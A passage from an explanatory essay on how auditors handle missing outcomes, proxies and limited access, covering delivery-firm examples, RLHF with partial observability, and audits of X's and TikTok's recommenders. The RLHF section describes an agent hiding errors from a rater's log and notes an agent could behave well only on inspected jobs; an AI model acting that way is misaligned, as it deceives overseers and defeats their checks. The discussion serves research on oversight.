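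That is, once the surrogate is known, also knowing the treatment does not help predict the outcome. In CAST, this would have required patients with equally few extra beats to have the same risk of death with or without the drug.

If the condition holds, the auditor can forecast the long-term effect. Suppose 30% of drivers with early back pain develop a serious injury within ten years, compared with 10% of the others. If a new route program raises the share with early pain from 20% to 25%, the expected injury rate rises from 14% to 15%. If the program also makes drivers sit for longer, and sitting damages their backs without causing pain in the first three months, the true increase will be larger.

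The forecast also assumes that early pain predicts injury as well under the new program as it did in the past. A hidden cause, such as age, can make this assumption false. Older drivers may be more prone to both early pain and later injury. If the new program causes pain in younger drivers, the drivers with pain will be younger on average than before, and the old figure of 30% may be too high for them.

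To test a surrogate directly, an auditor needs long-term outcomes for people with and without the treatment, which she lacks. If she has results from an earlier program, she can use those, but a surrogate that worked there may fail in the new program. Measuring several early signs, such as pain, grip strength and time off work, makes it less likely that an important effect will bypass all of them.

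### When the records contain only a proxy

Sometimes the record never contains the outcome, so waiting doesn't help. Courts know who was arrested, but not who committed a crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that researchers often assume proxies differ from true outcomes only by random noise, whereas arrests differ from offences in ways that are not random. If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents may be arrested more often for the same behaviour.

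De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate, and an algorithm helps by predicting whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. But a child can be at serious risk in a family that needs another kind of help. The researchers found cases that call workers treated as high-risk but models predicting removal did not. Models that learned from consistent expert decisions were more precise on these cases, although experts can share biases here too.

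If the auditor knows something about the proxy's errors, she can still calculate a range for the true outcome. Suppose 4% of drivers report a back injury each year, and she believes the firm's forms capture between 40% and 80% of real injuries. If nobody reports an injury falsely, the true rate is between $4/0.8 = 5\%$ and $4/0.4 = 10\%$. To compare two depots, she would also need to know whether their drivers are equally willing to report injuries.

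### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's attempts at a task, and training rewards the model for the kind of result they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when these people see only part of what the model did.

In one example, an agent installs software on a user's computer, and a rater judges it from a log of messages. The agent can hide errors by sending them somewhere other than the log. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater cannot tell whether the agent hid an error or never tried to install the software.

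Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user. A failure is worth −5 if the log shows it and −6 if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Half of all attempts succeed. When the rater sees an empty log, she believes there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, so she values an empty log at $0.1 \times (-6) = -0.6$.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
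|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 2.7 |

The 2.7 is the average of 6 for a success and −0.6 for a failure that leaves an empty log. Training will therefore favour hiding errors, although showing them is better for the user. In this example, only a rater who suspects that an empty log hides a failure more than five times in six would give the right feedback.

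Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the policy that training favours with the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation.* Raters overestimate the agent's results more than they would under the best policy, and the results look better to them.
- *Overjustification.* Raters underestimate the agent's results less than they would under the best policy, but the true value is lower.

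Hiding errors is deceptive inflation. Overjustification can occur when successful installations leave the log empty and the rater distrusts empty logs. The agent may then prove that it did the work by filling the log with details the user would rather not read. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

One of the paper's theorems proves that at least one of these failures must occur if training favours a policy that isn't truly best, and the best policy isn't among those that training favours. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as raters see it, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ the average amounts by which they overestimate and underestimate the results. Then

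$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

The policy that training favours has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the left side is larger. The right side can be larger only if overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen.

A developer who knew what raters believe when they see an empty log could account for those beliefs. In four small tests with simulated raters, this produced the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that test did not contain enough information to determine the right policy.

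The installation example shows that feedback can lack information even if the developer understands the rater perfectly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the developer can learn from the ratings only the average value the rater places on these two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Even many ratings could be consistent with her strongly objecting to an agent that is set to hide errors or not minding at all.

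These results come from small mathematical models, but experiments with people show a similar pattern. In a study by Wen and colleagues from later in 2024, cited by Lang and colleagues, people had only a few minutes to check a language model's answers. RLHF made the model more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks. In 2025, Lang and Patrick Forré proposed using language models to help represent what raters believe. That could correct some misleading feedback, but it cannot recover a preference that the ratings don't reflect.

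### Two worlds with the same records

The refused trips, the failed surrogate and the hidden errors are all cases in which two different situations produce the same data. If the two situations also differ in the outcome that matters, no analysis of those data can tell them apart.

To see why, imagine two versions of the parcel firm with identical records of routes, minutes and repairs. Drivers in one are exhausted, and drivers in the other are fine. An auditor applies some method to the records and concludes either "exhausted" or "fine". Because the records are the same, the method has the same probability $q$ of concluding "exhausted" at both firms. It is right with probability $q$ at the first firm and $1-q$ at the second, so

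$$P(\text{right at the first}) + P(\text{right at the second}) = q + (1-q) = 1.$$

If a method is nearly always right about one firm, it is nearly always wrong about the other. This is true of both a simple average and the most capable language model, even if each firm has a billion records, as long as the two sets of records have the same distribution.

Mansouri gives an example with selective labels. The outcome is either 0 or 1, and researchers know it for a quarter of the population. Half of the known outcomes are 0 and half are 1. One forecast is always 0 and the other is always 1, so each is wrong for half of the known cases. If every unknown outcome is 0, the forecast of 0 is wrong for only 12.5% of the whole population and the forecast of 1 is wrong for 87.5%. If every unknown outcome is 1, the figures are reversed. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the known cases which forecast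 is better.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that answer only when they are confident. Such a system might judge its confidence by the score of its best answer, or by how far that score is ahead of the second best. A developer needs some cases with known answers to find out which rule is better, because the scores alone don't determine it. The paper constructs two situations with the same scores and the same overall accuracy of 50%. If the system answers half of the cases, its accuracy on them is 100% under one rule and 50% under the other, but the better rule is different in each situation.

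The argument applies only if both situations are possible. An auditor who knows that the firm's drivers work twelve-hour shifts has reason to think they are tired, but that information isn't in the two identical sets of records. Before starting an analysis, she can try to describe two firms that would produce the records she has but differ in the outcome she cares about. If she succeeds, she needs new data or an assumption that rules one of them out.

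### Collecting the missing outcomes

When a decision prevents its outcome from being observed, the most direct remedy is to make some decisions at random. If the parcel firm had run 60 of the 300 refused trips, chosen at random, and 6 had ended in an accident, the estimated accident rate for refused trips would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4% to 20%. The rate for all 1,000 trips would then be between about 5% and 10%. This estimate requires no assumption about why the dispatcher refused the 300 trips.

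This would also have caused six accidents, which is a good reason against it. Random decisions are easier to justify when mistakes do little harm or the decision was close. A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants just below its threshold and accept some losses. But the results will cover only applicants near the threshold, so the worst-case range will still apply to the rest.

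The firm can learn how the program affects drivers by keeping some depots, preferably chosen at random, on the old system. The auditor can then compare injuries, resignations and accidents at the two groups of depots. For outcomes that appear slowly, the comparison has to run for years. The firm may not want to wait that long if the program saves money, and drivers who move between depots will make the program's effect harder to detect.

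A comparison group is also useful because a new system can change the behaviour that the old data describe. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that determine whose outcomes people see and also influence those outcomes. If drivers know that the program never refuses a trip, they may drive more carefully on ice, or the most cautious drivers may leave. Last winter's accident rates would then be a poor guide, even if the firm had recorded every accident.

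In other cases, the outcome exists but is expensive to obtain. Mansouri mentions a hospital that doesn't know what happened to patients who later received care elsewhere, but could find out by linking its records with other providers' records. If it can afford to trace only some patients, it does better to start with those whose outcomes are most uncertain and would make the largest difference to the result, relative to the cost of tracing them, than to choose patients at random.

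Mansouri tested this rule by hiding known loan repayments. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when the rule chose which to reveal, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. The measure of uncertainty depends on the researcher's limit on how much known and unknown cases can differ, so the reduction is only as reliable as that limit. A random sample removes less uncertainty but can show whether the limit was wrong.

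Random checks also help with raters who see only part of the work. Suppose raters give an average of $\bar r$ to a large number of jobs. The auditor picks $m$ of these jobs at random and has an expert inspect everything the agent did. If $r_j$ is the original rating of job $j$ and $v_j$ is the expert's, the corrected average is

$$\hat V = \bar r + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(v_j - r_j).$$

In the installation example, the agent that hides errors has an average rating of 2.7, and a full inspection would show that its ratings are 2.7 too high on average. With 100 inspections, the standard error of the correction is about 0.27, so the auditor would easily notice the problem. The agent must not be able to tell which jobs the expert will inspect, or it could behave well on those alone. The expert must also be able to see what matters, which becomes harder as the work gets more complicated.

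If the auditor can't reasonably collect the missing outcomes, her only remaining option is sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the result under a range of assumptions, as with the refused trips. This shows readers which assumption the conclusion depends on, so that somebody who knows the roads can object to it, but it adds no evidence about the missing outcomes. The auditor should agree on the range with the drivers before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards would let her get almost any answer she likes.

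## What outside auditors can see in recommender systems

The parcel firm let the auditor read a coefficient, join two sets of records and test drivers at the end of their shifts. People who audit recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos each user of a platform sees, rarely get this much cooperation. The blind spots they can find depend on what they can access.

Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by their access to the system. Users and external researchers usually have black-box access, so they see only what the system produces in response to their inputs. Auditors the company trusts may get grey-box access, which adds documents and controlled tests. The company's own teams have white-box access to the models and the data. Regulators have grey-box or white-box access.

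For recommender systems, four kinds of evidence matter most:

| Evidence | What an auditor can learn | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | What the feed shows to an account that behaves in a set way | How many real users behave like that |
| Volunteers' data | What real users see and what they think of it | Why the system chose it |
| Source code | Which rules and inputs the system could use | The settings in use and the effects on people |
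| Internal records | What the company measures and tests | Anything the company never recorded |

Researchers have studied Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) in several of these ways. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite an audit that used test accounts and found a right-leaning bias in new users' default timelines before the 2024 American election. They also cite Twitter's own study, which found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Audits of source code are much rarer. A 2025 review of 176 studies found only one that inspected code directly, and it didn't concern a recommender system.

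### Test accounts

An auditor can give a test account a fixed pattern of behaviour, such as watching every sad video to the end, and record what the platform recommends. If she runs several accounts that differ only in that behaviour, she has a paired test.

*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty International's research on TikTok. In some cases, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

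Test accounts give good evidence of what a feed can do, but they can't show how it affects users' moods or whether it serves their wishes. A script that always watches sad videos can't show how often real teenagers do so, or whether they would have looked for such videos anyway. Studies of YouTube found that users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier suspected that recommendations led users to political extremes.

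Test accounts can also give inconsistent results for reasons that an outsider can't see. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) mentions an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg obtained. According to the review, TikTok had a control group of about 10% of its users who didn't receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A test account in that group might have had a very different feed from one outside it. If TikTok chose the group at random, somebody with access to the company's records could find out what the changes achieved by comparing the group with other users.

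### What Twitter users said they wanted

Volunteers can tell an auditor how a feed affects them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) used this approach to measure outcomes that Twitter's ranking didn't count. In April 2023, the ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. None of these is a measure of whether people wanted to see the tweet or how it made them feel about their political opponents.

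In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 people. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed. The participant then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order and without duplicates.

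People choose whom to follow, so somebody who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets however Twitter orders them. Comparing the ranked timeline with the chronological one accounts for that choice. The table shows how much Twitter's ranking changed each outcome, in standard deviations of that outcome in the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger that the tweets expressed | +0.47 |
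| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Animosity towards the reader's opponents | +0.24 |
| Anxiety that the tweets expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness that the tweets expressed | +0.22 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |

Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and the significant results survived a strict correction for testing 26 outcomes. One hypothesis failed because readers reported feeling happier but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since a company would presumably keep whatever brings people back.

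The readers also didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so an auditor who looked only at time would have concluded that users liked the ranking.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the collected tweets each reader said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but it may have contained more tweets that agreed with the reader's views. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, and a platform that ranked by them would need to check whether readers were seeing a narrower range of opinion.

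The participants came from a site for paid online work, and each rated the tweets in a survey soon after the extension had collected them. The experiment can't show whether hostility lasts or builds up over months of use, or which part of the ranking favoured angry tweets.

### Walking back through X's code

An auditor might hope to answer that last question by reading the code. X published much of its recommender's code in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. The result runs to about 615,000 lines, far too many to read from beginning to end, so Bekavac and Mayer started with the timeline that users see and worked backwards:

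1. They used X's public statements to choose components to inspect, such as those that rely on Grok, X's language model.
2. They found the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each component.
3. They checked whether the component was reachable, meaning that the pipeline which serves users would actually call it. If it wasn't, they set it aside.
4. They traced each piece of information that the component uses until they found its source or the trail left the published code.
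5. They assigned the component to one of four classes and recorded every missing source as a dead end.

They found 13 dead ends, which fall into three of the classes:

| Class | What the auditor can see | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours | 0 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | A penalty for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow | 3 |
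| III: interface only | A call to an outside service and the kind of answer it returns | The model that predicts engagement | 6 |
| IV: opaque | A name | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into the feed | 4 |

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes with a paying subscriber's reply that X is considering showing to a user who doesn't follow the subscriber. The reply is one of about 1,700 candidates. The code drops it if it is more than 48 hours old, which an auditor can verify completely. Outside services then supply information such as the author's subscription badge, and an outside model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement. The code combines these probabilities into a score, then multiplies it by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. The reply keeps about 56% of its score, unless X has replaced the published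 factors with others.

So an auditor can fully check the simple rule about age, but the predictions and weights that matter most for the ranking are missing. Both of X's ranking models are dead ends, as are the settings that determine which components run. Three more dead ends concern Grok, which can label posts as spam, "slop" or low quality. The published code contains filters that remove posts with some of these labels, but it doesn't define the labels. An auditor can't find out which legitimate posts Grok mistakes for spam, or whether they come mostly from one group of users.

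The code can also show that the system receives an input without showing how much that input affects the ranking. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, but the ranking model still receives the subscriber badge as an input. The badge's influence could be large or close to zero, like that of the road-surface reading in the delivery program. To find out, an auditor would need X to run the model on pairs of posts that differ only in the badge. Bekavac and Mayer list this kind of comparison among the evidence researchers should request.

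### Thirty weights with a default of zero

If $p_k$ is the predicted probability of engagement of kind $k$, such as a like or a reply, a post's basic score is

$$\sum_k w_k\, p_k.$$

The code lists 30 weights of the type $w_k$, each with a default value of 0.0. With those defaults, every post would get a basic score of zero, so the predictions would not affect the order. X therefore almost certainly uses other values, which it sets outside the published code.

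Two invented posts show why the missing values matter:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 10% | 1% |
| Insult to a politician | 4% | 5% |

If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of $w$, the insult ranks higher when

$$0.04 + 0.05w > 0.10 + 0.01w,$$

which means when $w$ is above 1.5. Documentation that accompanied the 2023 release gave replies 27 times the weight of likes. With that weight, the insult scores 1.39 and the photograph 0.37. The 2025 release doesn't show which side of 1.5 the current weight is on.

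The published limits on the weights don't help an auditor much. X can set 22 of them anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000, so an auditor can't tell whether those kinds of engagement raise or lower a score. The weight for the chance that a user reports a post can be anything from −20,000 to 0. At the lower end, even a small risk of a report would push a post far down the ranking, while at zero, reports would be an ignored outcome. An auditor can normally list what the objective includes before looking for what it leaves out, but X's published code doesn't allow that.

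### Code that no longer runs

The 2025 update rebuilt the main feed around a single pipeline, but X left three older pipelines in the published code. The files for these older pipelines refer to 36 parameters that the release doesn't define. An auditor who only searched for undefined parameters would have counted them as 36 more hidden settings.

The July 2023 version defines all 36 parameters, but if the auditor had filled in those old values, she might have accused X of practices that nothing in its current pipeline carries out. One parameter let posts from verified authors reach strangers without the usual requirement that somebody in the stranger's network had liked the post or followed its author. Others belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. Seventeen are engagement weights from the 2023 ranking, so she couldn't safely use those to replace the missing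 weights either.

Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their own procedure would have produced such false findings without the reachability check. The check is limited because it follows the connections in the published code, which may differ from the code X runs. They also didn't examine the rewritten version of the recommender that X released in January 2026, after their analysis had begun.

### A legal duty to look for ignored outcomes

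Some auditors can demand records that a company would not otherwise publish. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the "systemic risks" that their services create, including risks to elections, public health and children, and take steps to reduce them. The law lists recommender system design as one source of these risks. In effect, each platform has to identify the outcomes that its ranking may be ignoring and try to address them.

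But the company writes its own assessment, so it can leave out the most revealing measures. In a press release of 6 February 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, the European Commission accuses TikTok of disregarding important signs of compulsive use when it assessed its risks, including how much time children spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

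TikTok could presumably calculate from its own logs how often users open the app and how long children use it at night. An auditor with test accounts can't, because the auditor decides when those accounts open the app. The European Commission had TikTok's risk reports and internal data, and it also interviewed experts on addiction. If a recommender system is built to increase viewing time, a child's extra hour at two in the morning should worry the company, but it also adds to the total the company is trying to raise.

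In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson who called the Commission's account "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge it.

### Rabbit holes

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, of 6 November 2026, describes how the feed recommends more videos of one type as a user interacts more with that type. The Commission argues that this can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

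Investigators chose to examine videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Martin reports that officials said these videos could appear harmless in isolation but become damaging through repetition. An audit that checked one video at a time could have approved them all, so an auditor has to examine the whole sequence a person sees.

The Commission also examined TikTok's remedies. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* summarises the Commission's view that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's request to see less of something. A user who presses "not interested" but keeps watching may therefore still get the same videos. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on users' explicit requests. The Twitter experiment gives some reason to think this could help, although it studied a different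 platform and found a possible side effect.

The Commission said that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly. If that is right, TikTok ignored a harm that somebody at the company had noticed, which is harder to excuse than failing to notice it.

Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes TikTok's reply that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and distort how the platform works. TikTok said it had a strong record of protecting users and gave them direct control over what they see.

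Both findings were preliminary when the Commission announced them. TikTok can inspect the evidence, respond in writing and offer changes. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission opened these proceedings in February 2024 and had not fined TikTok in them by 24 November 2026, when Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) appeared.

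### How much access an audit needs

The Commission's investigators had internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for checking whether the feed keeps repeating harmful material, but they would need access to answer a question about causes, such as whether X gives paying subscribers more reach. Similarly, only the teams with training data could explain the model's behaviour in Anthropic's blind auditing game.

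The cause matters because it determines the remedy. If angry tweets come from the list of candidates, changing the weights may achieve little. The cause can also matter in court. American and European law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that this protection doesn't cover the platforms' own design decisions. An audit that traced a harm to one of those decisions would be evidence of who was responsible.

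They ask platforms for specific disclosures. X, for example, could publish the weights it uses, mark the code that runs, and document Grok's instructions and its error rate for each label. With the weights, an auditor could work out which engagement the system rewards without seeing the prediction models.

Companies object to full disclosure for two main reasons. Their ranking methods are valuable trade secrets, and disclosure would help people manipulate the system. Some evidence supports the second objection, since bloggers have already studied X's code for ways to reach more people. If everybody knew that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, many would write posts designed to start arguments. Spammers would benefit even more from a full description of the spam filter. The Commission similarly keeps its own test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. Vadlamani and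 colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a company engineering its results on a test.

These are good reasons for not publishing everything, but much weaker reasons for refusing confidential access. The DSA lets approved researchers request non-public data that they need to study systemic risks. It neither mentions nor excludes source code. The drawback of confidential access is that the public has to trust findings that nobody else can check. When a company withholds something citing security, outsiders can't judge whether the reason is genuine.

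Researchers also have trouble getting data they are legally entitled to. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. Two months earlier, it had made a preliminary finding against TikTok over researchers' access to public data.

Dittmer thinks the main weakness of the DSA is that it puts the burden of proof on regulators. They start from a platform's own report and must show that it is inadequate, without clear standards to compare it with. She wants the EU to set binding design rules and make companies prove that they comply. Auditors would then have a firm criterion for the harms that the rules cover, but not for other harms.

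### When the system changes after the audit

An audit describes the system as it was when the auditor examined it. In March 2023, Elon Musk, then Twitter's chief executive, said the company would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. Since its first release, the public code has had only two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. If Musk's figure was accurate, the company changed its live system roughly 400 to 800 times between those two updates. Most of those changes may have been trivial, but an outsider couldn't have known that from reading the public code.

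*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) is about the same problem in large AI models that companies offer over the internet. A silent update is an undisclosed change that materially affects how a system behaves for its users. The company can make one by changing a safety filter or the model's standing instructions, as OpenAI did (openly) during the GPT-4o episode, without retraining the model.

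Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model developers on how well an outsider could follow such changes. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Most developers published detailed safety tests, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering users was the one tested.

A developer can replace a model without changing its name, as DeepSeek did several times with "deepseek-chat". All nine developers offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. Six have terms of service that restrict performance tests, or that forbid competitive uses in a way that could discourage independent testing.

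The scores measure disclosure, so they don't show how often companies make silent updates or how much harm these do. One author did the scoring and the other then checked the evidence. The study covers general-purpose models, not recommender systems, but it is relevant to X, whose recommender can now use labels from Grok. If X changed Grok's instructions, the filters could start removing different posts without any change to the published code.

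Abraham and Bucknall propose that a company should have to disclose a change or repeat its tests when its system gains a new capability or behaves measurably differently, or when the company replaces an important component. They also want legal protection for people who run tests in the public interest.

Until companies accept such obligations, an outside auditor has to watch for changes herself. She can send a language model the same questions every week and compare the answers. A recommender is harder to monitor because the posts change daily, so an angrier feed may only mean that the news is worse. To help account for this, she can follow the design of the Twitter experiment and collect the same volunteers' ranked and chronological timelines at the same time. Bad news should make both timelines angrier, so a sudden change in the gap between them would be better evidence that the platform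 has altered its ranking.

An auditor should keep everything she collects, with dates. X stores the label that Grok gives to each post, but Grok may produce a different label if somebody later runs it on the same post. In that case, even with full access to the model, she would need the label that X stored at the time to reconstruct why a user saw a particular post last spring.
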